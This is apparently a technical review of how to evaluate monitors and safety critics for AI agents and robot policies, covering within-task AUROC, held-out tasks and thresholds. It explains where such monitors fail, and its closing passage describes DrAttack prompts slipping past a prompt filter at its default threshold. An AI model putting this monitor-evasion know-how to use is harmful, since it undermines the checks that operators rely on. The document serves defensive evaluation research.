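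The choice of weights can change the average a lot. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, tested a model that predicts death after brain injury at 35 European hospitals. The average within-hospital discrimination was 0.75 when they weighted hospitals equally and 0.84 when they weighted each hospital by the precision of its estimate. An evaluator should therefore fix the weights in advance and publish the result for each task.

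Within-task AUROC needs several attempts at the same task. If a benchmark has only one attempt per task, *w* is zero and every pair compares different tasks. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), a single-author preprint on reasoning models, points out that such a test cannot show whether a probe has learned anything about the attempt itself. The evaluator can still train a baseline on information available before the attempt starts, such as the task's wording and category, and check whether adding the attempt improves its AUROC. When Bulut did this for two small models on mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85 (95 per cent interval for the difference −0.05 to +0.17). That interval is too wide to rule out either no benefit or a moderate one.

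### Task difficulty and failed runs in software agents

The most thorough application of this decomposition to agent monitors is a preprint on task failure rather than safety violations, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers had reported AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for predicting failure from an agent's trajectory. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspected that much of this performance came from recognising hard tasks, and they collected public records in which the same model had attempted the same task several times.

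In their data, one agent solved one Django programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten, the same proportions as tasks A and B above. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.50.

The main data came from three collections:

| Collection | Trajectories | Tasks | Models | Share of model–task combinations with both outcomes |
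|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22.0% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 27.6% |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 21.9% |

The first two collections consist of programming tasks, and the third covers ten domains. A fourth, used for probes, has ten attempts by each of two models at each of 500 programming tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compare attempts only if both the task and the model are the same. Only task-model combinations with at least one success and one failure contribute to the within-task AUROC, which weights each combination by its number of pairs.

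Their predictors used features of the first few turns of each trajectory, including message lengths, signs of errors, repetition and the words in the text. No task appeared in both the training and test parts of a fold, so the results are for unseen tasks. They computed the pooled and within-task figures from the same predictions, so any gap between the two comes from the choice of pairs.

They compared these predictors with several that use no information from the attempt itself. The strongest is a difficulty oracle, which scores each attempt by the model's failure rate on that task. It needs earlier outcomes, so an operator couldn't use it on a new task, but it shows how well a predictor can do using difficulty alone. On LiveClawBench, they also tried a predictor that uses only the task's domain and the difficulty tier assigned by the benchmark's creators.

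| Collection | Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| SWE-agent | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-agent | First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| SWE-agent | First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| SWE-agent | Difficulty oracle | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| SWE-rebench | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| SWE-rebench | Difficulty oracle | 0.974 | 0.500 |
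| LiveClawBench | Early turns | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |
| LiveClawBench | Domain and difficulty tier | 0.826 | 0.500 |

On SWE-rebench, the predictor did no better than chance at telling a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task, yet its pooled AUROC was about 0.67. On LiveClawBench, predicting from the domain and difficulty tier gave a higher pooled AUROC than predicting from the trajectory. Same-task pairs were at most 0.07 per cent of all pairs in these collections, so even a perfect within-task ranking would barely have changed the pooled AUROC.

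When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated the oracle's score for the pooled figure, they left out the attempt being scored so that its own outcome couldn't help to predict it. Doing the same within a task gives a meaningless result, as Bulut also explains. If four of ten attempts failed, a failed attempt gets a score of 3/9 from the other nine, and a successful one gets 4/9. Every failure then scores below every success, and the AUROC is 0. For the within-task figure, the researchers used the plain failure rate, which is the same for all ten attempts and gives an AUROC of 0.5.

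They also checked whether the policy's activations contain information that the visible trajectory lacks. They trained linear probes on activations from four layers of each model, after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For Laguna-XS.2, the pooled AUROC was 0.107 higher than the within-task AUROC. A baseline that used only the length of the trajectory so far had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe's at all four turn counts, but its within-task AUROC was also about 0.50.

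The probes worked. They recovered a planted feature that encoded the outcome, and they identified the code repository almost perfectly from activations. Some repositories are also harder than others. With 142 usable tasks for Laguna-XS.2, the test could only detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, so a weaker signal may exist.

Bulut found a similar gap with many more attempts per task, using 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at each of 128 mathematics problems. A probe on the activations after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with a sufficient mix of right and wrong answers, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. A second probe, trained on activations with each problem's average subtracted, reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Separate probes fitted to each problem reached 0.78 to 0.92 on three of them, where failures were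 rare. Early warning can therefore be possible on a few tasks even when the average within-task AUROC is near 0.5.

### Later turns, weaker models and existing monitors

On SWE-agent, the within-task signal was negligible at first but grew as the attempt went on. Among the 63,657 attempts that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The same attempts were measured throughout, so the rise wasn't caused by short attempts dropping out. A monitor judged only on early turns may therefore look worse than it would later, though a later warning leaves less time to act.

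Failures were also easier to recognise in weaker models. On LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest of the 17 models, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures are rough because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. Still, the same pattern held on SWE-agent, where the AUROC after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

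Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested monitors that other teams had built. The released version of EarlyEval had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. At that point, all attempts at a task look the same, so the within-task AUROC was 0.500. By the end of the attempt, the pooled AUROC had reached 0.77, but the within-task AUROC was still below 0.58.

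Another monitor, Automata, had no public code, so the team rebuilt it from its description and came close to its published pooled AUROC (0.806 against 0.799). After one turn, the rebuilt version had a pooled AUROC of 0.565 and a within-task AUROC of 0.507. The original evaluation also included a checkpoint 25 per cent of the way through each attempt, which can't be located during a live attempt because the final length isn't yet known. The AUROC at this checkpoint was 0.630, compared with 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text, so much of the advantage probably came from information the checkpoint leaked about the attempt's length.

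The evidence is mostly about programming, and some of it concerns models that are weak by current standards. The researchers found similarly small shares of same-task pairs in a benchmark of customer-service agents, which suggests that the measurement problem is general. The monitors' weakness may not extend to safety monitoring, however. An agent that sends customer records to an outside address takes a visible action, while an agent that misunderstands a bug may look much like one that understands it. Safety monitors could therefore have a higher within-task AUROC than these failure predictors, but a pooled result alone can't show that.

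### Comparing attempts by the same policy

A within-task AUROC can still be misleading if the attempts come from different policies. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) examined 3,492 attempts by seven models at 500 programming tasks, where each model had tried each task once. Every same-task pair compares two different models, so a predictor can do well by recognising which model is weaker.

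Among the 2,840 attempts still running after 20 steps, a score based only on each model's overall failure rate had a within-task AUROC of 0.724. Two predictors that used the trajectory but not the model's name had AUROCs of 0.604 and 0.610.

Shi and Assunção then divided the same-task pairs by whether the generally weaker or stronger model had failed. The two predictors ordered 68 and 69 per cent of pairs correctly when the weaker model had failed. When the stronger model had failed, they ordered 42 per cent correctly, which is worse than chance. A monitor that detected failing attempts would do better than chance in both groups, so these predictors had apparently learned to recognise the models' general ability.

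*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives another example of how AUROC can be high with little information about the tasks. Predictions of which agents would solve which tasks had an AUROC of 0.715 even when every task was assigned the same difficulty. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

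The same confusion could affect safety data such as RAS-Eval, where one model produced all the attacked sessions but only some of the ordinary ones. Comparing sessions within each task would not remove the difference in models, so the evaluator would have to compare sessions by the same model on the same task.

### Ranking actions at a single moment

Even attempts by one policy at one task differ in ways the policy doesn't control. A bottle may be right beside the cup a robot has to pick up in one attempt and absent in the next. A critic that detects the bottle can predict an unsafe outcome even if it can't distinguish safe movements from unsafe ones. Within-decision AUROC removes this advantage by comparing only alternative actions in the same state, or alternative answers to the same prompt.

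Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured both kinds of performance for safety critics in a simulator. VLAs are partly random, so they can propose different movements for the same robot in the same state. Bolla sampled 16 candidate movements at each decision, each a half-second sequence of ten actions. A candidate was unsafe if, for example, it pushed an object other than the target by more than 5 millimetres, caused a contact force above 200 newtons or tilted a carried object too far.

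The simulator can save its state, play out one candidate, return to the saved state and play out the next, so every candidate gets a label. A physical robot can carry out only one of them. The simulator also provides a perfect predictor for comparison. When Bolla used it to check the robot's movements and replace unsafe ones, the share of safe episodes for the policy π0.5 rose by 11.5 percentage points on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and by 23.5 points on LIBERO-10. Some of that gain came from two short fallback motions that lift the arm away when all 16 candidates are unsafe.

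Bolla trained six critics on the simulator's labels for all 16 candidates at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate along with object positions, camera images or features from the policy. The sixth received only the state, so it had to give every candidate at a decision the same score.

| Critic | Pooled AUROC | Within-decision AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five that see the candidate | 0.778–0.864 | 0.551–0.560 |
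| One that sees only the state | 0.864 | 0.500 |

The critic that was not given the action matched the best pooled AUROC of those that were, so a critic can reach a pooled AUROC of 0.864 without distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. The other five critics were only slightly better than chance at separating safe from unsafe actions within a single decision, and none had a 95 per cent interval extending above 0.591. Training one of them specifically to rank candidate actions made no real difference.

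The within-decision figure uses only the test set's 289 contested decisions, which have both safe and unsafe candidates. At the 104 where the robot's default movement was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a random pick. The interval for the critic, 47 to 64 per cent, lies above the random rate, so the critic had learned something about the actions. An operator relying on it in these cases would still choose an unsafe action about 44 per cent of the time.

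A further experiment showed that choosing a safe movement requires more precise information than detecting an unsafe one. Bolla gave the simulator object positions with a median error of 2.35 millimetres. The simulator could still be used to detect decisions where the default movement was unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.95. But the rate of picking a safe alternative at contested decisions fell from 100 to 61 per cent, compared with 28 per cent by chance. Candidate movements from one policy tend to be similar, so a few millimetres can determine which of them hits an obstacle.

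This is a workshop paper by one author, and all its results come from simulation. The critics learned from a single policy's behaviour. Bolla held out object layouts, not tasks, so the robot's test instructions also appeared in training. New tasks would probably make ranking harder, so the split probably doesn't explain the low within-decision figures. But the pooled figures may be higher than they would be on unseen tasks.

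The training data may explain part of the weakness. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions, or 3.6 per cent, were contested, and the rest give a critic no example of a safe and an unsafe action in the same state. When Bolla retrained critics with a quarter of the contested decisions and then with all of them, within-decision ranking improved slightly. A much larger set of contested decisions might produce a useful critic. The experiment still shows that a critic can have a good pooled AUROC and almost no ability to rank actions within a decision, which a developer needs when using its score to tune a policy.

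### When pooled AUROC is the right measure

The choice of measure depends on which cases the operator will compare.

| Use of the score | Cases to compare | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sort a mixed stream of tasks for review | Any two cases in the stream | Pooled AUROC |
| Stop or restart an attempt at a given task | Attempts at that task by the same policy | Within-task AUROC |
| Choose between possible actions or answers | Alternatives for the same state or prompt | Within-decision AUROC |

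Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 assignments a day and its reviewers can read 100 of them. The reviewers want the 100 most likely to contain something unsafe, whatever the reason. If clean-up jobs go wrong more often than report editing, a monitor that puts clean-up jobs first does what they need. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, note that the pooled curve describes rules that apply a common threshold to everyone, as this review queue does to every assignment.

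Replays of recorded attempts illustrate how useful task-level information can be. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues gave an agent 500 programming tasks and a budget of 2 million tokens. Working through the tasks in order solved 53 on average, while choosing them by estimated chance of success and token use solved 162. In a separate test with a different model, adding a monitor that stopped unpromising attempts after five turns did not increase the number solved.

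They then simulated better monitors and found that early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with one budget and 0.93 with a smaller one. Those thresholds concern wasted tokens. An operator who wants to prevent serious harm might accept many needless stops, so a weaker monitor could still be useful.

Pooled AUROC is only informative about a review queue if the test has roughly the same mix of tasks as the queue. In the first worked example, suppose task B becomes ten times as common, with 100 unsafe and 900 safe cases, while task A stays the same. The classifier's scores and the share of unsafe cases within each task don't change, but the pooled AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.73. This is because more than half of the pairs of unsafe and safe cases now come from within task B, where the classifier can't separate them. The within-task AUROC is 0.5 both before and after the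 change.

An evaluator should also compare the pooled result with a baseline that uses only information about the task. On LiveClawBench, the failure rate in a model's other attempts at the same task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the full trajectory raised it to 0.923. A company with records of past failures would therefore gain little from the monitor on familiar tasks. A new task has no such records, so the fair baseline is one that predicts risk from the assignment's wording, domain and tools.

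## Judging results on unseen tasks when the tasks are few

An average over tasks depends on which tasks the evaluator happened to hold out. Robot studies often hold out only three tasks, since each new one takes work to set up and run. An evaluator may then have hundreds of attempts but only three observations of how well a detector works on a new task.

### The SAFE detector on new tasks

The detector in *SAFE* uses activations from the last layer of the vision-language-action model (VLA), just before it converts them into movements. At each step, the detector reduces them to a single list of numbers, for example by averaging. A two-dimensional plot of these activations for the policy π0-FAST inspired the design. In that plot, failed attempts at different LIBERO-10 tasks landed in the same region. OpenVLA's failures instead formed many small clusters, and on the real robot the successes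 and failures overlapped.

The researchers trained two small networks on the activations. SAFE-MLP has two layers, rates each step independently of earlier ones, and keeps a running total of the ratings. SAFE-LSTM has one recurrent layer, which carries information from step to step. Small networks have less capacity to memorise the training tasks, and these two usually train in under a minute.

One of the baselines needs no network. It uses the Mahalanobis distance,

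*d*(*e*) = √[(*e* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − *μ*)]

where *e* is the current list of activations, *μ* is the average of a reference group, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which describes how much the group varies in each direction. The baseline's score is the distance from successful training attempts minus the distance from failed ones.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over three random divisions of the tasks into seen and unseen.

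| Policy and benchmark | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.620 | 0.589 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.936 | 0.838 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.771 | 0.743 |
| π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.884 | 0.528 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The Mahalanobis baseline's AUROC falls by an average of 0.128 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.034 for SAFE-MLP. But about 70 per cent of the baseline's drop comes from SimplerEnv, a simulator in which the researchers held out one of four tasks for each of two robots. The baseline's AUROC there has a standard deviation of 0.32, so it depended heavily on which tasks were held out. On LIBERO-10 alone, the average AUROC on unseen tasks is 0.757 for SAFE-MLP and 0.723 for the baseline, and the baseline does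 better with two of the three policies. So the evidence that SAFE-MLP transfers better than this baseline rests largely on a few SimplerEnv tasks.

The three LIBERO rows are not independent tests either, because they use the same ten tasks, all familiar to the policies from fine-tuning.

Results were worse on the real robot, where no detector had an AUROC above 0.64 on unseen tasks. The AUROC of a baseline that measures the distance to the nearest training examples fell from 0.80 on seen tasks to 0.60 on unseen ones. *SAFE* attributes the weak results to a more varied set of tasks, whose failures have less in common. The balance of the data may also contribute, because the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for every real-robot task. Recognising risky tasks therefore could not improve a detector's score, whereas in LIBERO it could.

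### Six tasks in every combination

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used six tasks, such as putting a flower in a vase, from the simulated benchmark VLABench. They trained detectors on three tasks and tested them on the other three, in all 20 possible combinations. Each task was therefore seen in ten splits and unseen in ten, so its AUROC when seen can be compared directly with its AUROC when unseen. With a single split, a lower AUROC on the unseen tasks might only mean that those tasks are harder.

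The positive cases were attempts in which the researchers disturbed the camera images with noise, colour shifts, blur or black patches. The detectors had to distinguish disturbed attempts from normal ones, whether or not the robot failed, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting unsafe behaviour.

The table gives AUROCs for individual moments, each one a point at which the robot replanned.

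| Task | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, unseen | SAFE-MLP, seen | SAFE-MLP, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add condiment | 0.976 | 0.761 | 0.953 | 0.943 |
| Insert flower | 0.999 | 0.910 | 0.961 | 0.955 |
| Select drink | 0.996 | 0.885 | 0.979 | 0.978 |
| Select fruit | 0.998 | 0.932 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
| Select mahjong tile | 0.999 | 0.885 | 0.974 | 0.948 |
| Select toy | 0.996 | 0.934 | 0.952 | 0.943 |

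The Mahalanobis detector was almost perfect on seen tasks but lost 0.11 on average on unseen ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. A new task moves even normal activations away from those of the training tasks, so differences unrelated to the disturbance can dominate the distance.

SAFE-MLP lost only about 0.01, but it lost a little on every task. This loss doesn't show in the pooled AUROC, which rose from 0.917 on seen tasks to 0.935 on unseen ones.

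Bhardwaj and colleagues also built a detector of their own, which checks whether the robot is making progress. A linear probe on the policy's activations estimates the share of the attempt that remains, *τ*. The score at step *t* is

*V*(*t*) = *τ* − (1 − *t*/*T*)

where *T* is the task's usual duration. Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps and the robot gets stuck halfway. At step 80, the probe still estimates that 0.5 of the attempt remains, when only 0.2 should, so the score is 0.3. The detector needs no disturbed examples for training, but it does need the usual duration of each new task. If that estimate comes from attempts at the new task, the task is not entirely unseen.

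Which detector did best depended on what the researchers held out. For whole attempts at unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP had a pooled AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.851 for the progress detector. When they instead held out two of the four kinds of disturbance, the progress detector did better, with 0.960 compared with 0.894 for SAFE-MLP.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used a policy already fine-tuned on all ten VLABench tasks, including the six unseen ones, though they describe those six as outside its training distribution. The policy had apparently memorised the scenes. When the researchers changed the fruit named in an instruction, it still reached for the original fruit in all ten attempts. The results on these six tasks are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would perform on tasks that are new to the policy too.

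The choice of training tasks also mattered. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the progress probe on every combination of one to nine VLABench tasks and measured its *R*² on the rest, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With three training tasks, the mean *R*² was about 0.37, and adding more tasks barely raised it. The best combinations reached about 0.85, while some fell below zero, so testing only one combination could have made the probe look accurate or worse than predicting the average.

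### Different failures, caught at different times

Seligmann and colleagues combined two detectors that need no failed attempts for training. One measures the Mahalanobis distance between the current activations and those from the policy's fine-tuning data. The other, their comparison of successive plans, divides the disagreement between plans by the robot's speed. The fine-tuning data cover the test tasks, so the results are for familiar tasks, but they still show how much a comparison can depend on the choice of tasks.

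The plan comparison had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.97 with the policy X-VLA on a real-robot task called Cups, against 0.78 for the distance. On another task, Drawer, the distance did better, with 0.90 against 0.83. An evaluator who tested on only one of these tasks could pick the wrong detector for the other. Seligmann and colleagues found that the plan comparison works well when a failing robot moves jerkily, while the distance is better at catching a robot that keeps repeating a failed action.

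On the Kitchen task, both had a precision–recall area of 1.00 with X-VLA, but the distance tended to react sooner, with a delay area of 0.20 against 0.25. An evaluator should therefore also report the delay for each task, especially if the operator has to step in before damage occurs.

### Why safety may transfer worse than skill

These detectors targeted failed tasks, disturbed images or unusual behaviour. Safety violations on new tasks may be harder to detect. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a policy's safe behaviour may transfer less well than its skill, though the argument is about policies, not classifiers.

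They treat learning as finding a rule that turns a description of a task into a controller for that task. How hard the rule is to learn depends partly on its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that produced it. If this constant is high, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so learning a controller for one helps little with the other.

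Slutzky and colleagues compare the best controller when safety is ignored with the best controller under worst-case disturbances. In the simplest system their theorem covers, the state is a single number. At each step, the new state is *a* times the old one, plus the action and any disturbance. If the cost of actions has a weight of 1, the theorem reduces to

Lip(safe) ≥ Lip(unsafe) / (6*a*)

for positive *a* below about 0.26. With *a* = 0.1, the safe rule's constant is at least 1.67 times as large. With *a* = 0.2, the bound is only 0.83 times, so it doesn't establish that the safe rule is harder to learn. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe rule, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

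They also trained policies to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher and measured how far the policies' actions differed from the teacher's.

| Policy and teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadcopter, teacher avoids danger zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Simulated quadcopter, teacher ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-records agent, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
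| Customer-records agent, teacher ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The customer-records agent was a language model with about a billion parameters. The study covers only imitation learning, and its errors measure distance from a teacher's behaviour rather than the number of accidents.

The theorem doesn't imply that safety classifiers transfer badly, because a classifier only has to rank actions, which is easier than producing them as a policy must. A similar difficulty could still arise if the line between safe and unsafe shifts sharply between similar tasks. For example, sending a file to an outside address may be required in one task and a serious breach in another. If the gap between seen and unseen tasks is small for task failure, it may still be large for safety violations.

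### Uncertainty from cases and from tasks

An average AUROC is uncertain because it is computed from a sample of the tasks the robot might face and, for each task, a sample of the attempts it might have made.

For a single task, the Hanley–McNeil formula approximates the standard error (SE) of an AUROC of *A* from *m* unsafe and *n* safe cases:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*)

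Here *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two random unsafe cases both outscore the same safe one, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) approximates the chance that one unsafe case outscores two safe ones. For an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 50 unsafe and 50 safe attempts, the standard error is about 0.045, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly ±0.09. The formula assumes independent cases, so it applies to whole attempts and not to the many similar moments within an attempt.

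Now suppose that three held-out tasks, each with 100 attempts, have AUROCs of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95. The average is 0.80. A *t*-interval for the average over new tasks is

mean ± *t* · *s* / √*T*

where *s* is the standard deviation between tasks (0.15), *T* is the number of tasks, and *t* is 4.30 for a 95 per cent interval from three tasks. The result is ±0.37, so the interval runs from 0.43 to beyond 1, the highest possible AUROC. Computing it on a log-odds scale keeps it below 1 but still gives a range of 0.22 to 0.99. An evaluator who applied the Hanley–McNeil formula to all 300 attempts as if they came from one task would instead report about ±0.05.

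With the same standard deviation between tasks, the interval narrows as the number of tasks grows.

| Held-out tasks | Interval for the average over new tasks | Interval for the next single task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.37 | ±0.75 |
| 5 | ±0.19 | ±0.46 |
| 10 | ±0.11 | ±0.36 |
| 20 | ±0.07 | ±0.32 |
| 50 | ±0.04 | ±0.30 |

The last column matters to an operator about to use the detector on one new task. Testing on more tasks improves the estimate of the average, but it doesn't reduce the variation between tasks.

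Running more attempts at the same tasks improves the precision of the average AUROC much less than adding tasks does. If the true AUROCs vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.12, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.045, the average over three tasks has a standard error of 0.074. Ten times as many attempts at those tasks would reduce it only to 0.070, while three times as many tasks would reduce it to 0.043.

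The baselines in *SAFE* show a similar pattern. With π0 on LIBERO-10, a baseline that compares activations by the angle between them had an AUROC of 0.70 on unseen tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across splits. π0 succeeded in 85.2 per cent of attempts, so three tasks would typically include about 22 failures among 150 attempts. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.07 for those numbers, so much of the variation probably came from the choice of tasks.

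All these intervals depend on the held-out tasks being a random sample of the tasks the operator cares about. Benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random, and no formula can correct for a benchmark that differs from real use.

### Resampling whole tasks

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. To reflect uncertainty about new tasks, it has to draw whole tasks:

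1. From the *T* held-out tasks, draw *T* at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the attempts at each drawn task together.
3. Recompute the average AUROC, or the difference between two detectors.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Zhai and Wang (2026) used this approach in *Selective Rollout*, a study of training efficiency, not safety. They had a language model attempt each of 100 household tasks eight times in a text simulator and tested a rule for stopping unpromising groups of attempts early. The rule cut running time by 13.25 per cent. They resampled the 100 tasks 1,000 times, keeping each task's eight attempts together, and obtained a 95 per cent interval of 7.55 to 19.12 per cent for this reduction.

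This bootstrap does not work well with very few tasks. In the three-task example, one draw in 27 contains only the task with an AUROC of 0.65, and one in 27 contains only the task with 0.95. The middle 95 per cent therefore runs from 0.65 to 0.95, less than half the width of the *t*-interval. The bootstrap can't produce a task worse than the worst one in the data. With three tasks, it is better to report the three results and say that the average over new tasks is almost unknown.

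Running more random seeds does not make up for having few tasks. A seed sets the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights, so repeating the test with new seeds measures how much those choices affect the result. Suppose an evaluator runs five seeds on each of the three tasks and, within each task, gets almost the same AUROC from every seed. Treating the 15 results as independent would shrink the interval from ±0.37 to ±0.07, although the detector has not been tested on any additional tasks. The evaluator should average over seeds within each task, then compute the interval from the three averages.

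The intervals that Seligmann and colleagues report for their real-robot tests come from three random seeds on the same recorded attempts. With the policy π0.5, their combined detector has an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.62 to 0.64 on Cups and 0.96 to 0.97 on Stack T. These narrow ranges reflect only randomness in the detector, so they don't indicate how well it would do on a seventh task. The plan comparison has no random component, so its results have no interval.

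In *SAFE*, each seed also changed which tasks were unseen, which is more informative. But three random draws of three tasks from ten cover only six or seven different tasks on average, and at least one task will almost certainly (99 per cent) be drawn more than once. The 20 splits used by Bhardwaj and colleagues also contain only six tasks, so dividing the standard deviation by √20 would make the results look much more certain than they are.

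### What to report

For a test on unseen tasks, an evaluator should report:

- the AUROC for each held-out task, with the numbers of unsafe and safe cases
- the average over tasks, with an interval based on the number of tasks
- the AUROC on the worst task, with its standard error
- the gap between seen and unseen tasks, with an interval
- the variation between seeds, as a separate figure

Zhai and Wang's results by task type show why the class counts are necessary. Their score was meant to predict whether all eight attempts at a task would earn the same reward. A group of attempts counts as a positive if they did.

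| Type of task | Groups | Positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 24 | 13 | 0.62 |
| Pick up two objects and place | 20 | 13 | 0.91 |
| Cool, then place | 19 | 5 | 0.48 |
| Clean, then place | 18 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Heat, then place | 11 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Look at an object in light | 8 | 2 | 1.00 |

The two types with perfect results have only one and two positives, respectively. Random scores would rank a single positive above ten negatives one time in 11, and two positives above six negatives one time in 28. The Hanley–McNeil formula can't measure this uncertainty because it gives a standard error of zero whenever the AUROC is 1. Without these two types, the average AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.64. Zhai and Wang mark both results as unreliable, but a reader who saw only the average wouldn't know how much it depended on three positives.

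The task with the lowest AUROC matters because an operator may be running that kind of task, but its AUROC is probably low partly by chance. If ten tasks all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.045, the lowest estimate would average about 0.73. In the table above, the lowest is 0.48, from five positives and 14 negatives, with a standard error of about 0.15. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a useless score from a moderately good one, so the next step would be to collect more cases from that kind of task.

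The seen–unseen gap is easiest to interpret when each task is seen in some training runs and unseen in others, as in the study by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The evaluator can then subtract each task's unseen AUROC from its seen AUROC and compute a *t*-interval for the mean difference. For individual moments, the differences across the six tasks average 0.110 for the Mahalanobis detector (interval 0.05 to 0.17) and 0.011 for SAFE-MLP (interval 0.002 to 0.019). These intervals are approximate because the detectors share training tasks. The seen AUROC should also be measured on attempts held out of training, or the gap will include ordinary overfitting.

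The same method can compare two detectors. For whole attempts at unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP's AUROC is 0.040 higher than the progress detector's on average, with an interval from just above zero to 0.08. SAFE-MLP scores 0.088 higher on the toy task and slightly lower on the mahjong task. Six tasks are barely enough to show that SAFE-MLP is better on average, and they don't show which detector would do better on the next task.

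## Setting a threshold that holds on new tasks

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a good ranking, and for a new task the operator usually has to reuse a threshold set on familiar tasks. That works only if scores on the new task fall in roughly the same range. A uniform shift in the new task's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but can greatly change the error rates at the old threshold.

Suppose safe and unsafe scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is 0.95, and 5 per cent of safe cases on familiar tasks exceed the threshold.

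| Scores on the new task | AUROC | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on familiar tasks | 0.95 | 5% | 75% |
| All higher by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 26% | 95% |
| All lower by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 0.4% | 37% |

Reviewers can notice an upward shift in scores because they get more false alarms. A downward shift is harder to notice because the monitor raises few or no alarms, which the operator may take as a sign that the behaviour is safe.

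### Attacks that scored below the threshold

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt filter that converts each prompt into an embedding and uses decision trees to estimate the probability that it is harmful. They chose a threshold of 0.25 on validation data and tested the filter on three kinds of attack. It caught all 60 prompts with optimised suffixes and all 100 Base64-encoded prompts, but none of the 60 made with DrAttack, which breaks up a harmful request and hides it in a harmless-looking structure, such as a research scenario.

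| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.07 | 0% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.03 | 100% |

Ahmed and colleagues report that none of 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.027. These figures imply an AUROC of 1 for DrAttack against benign prompts, but a true positive rate of zero at the default threshold.

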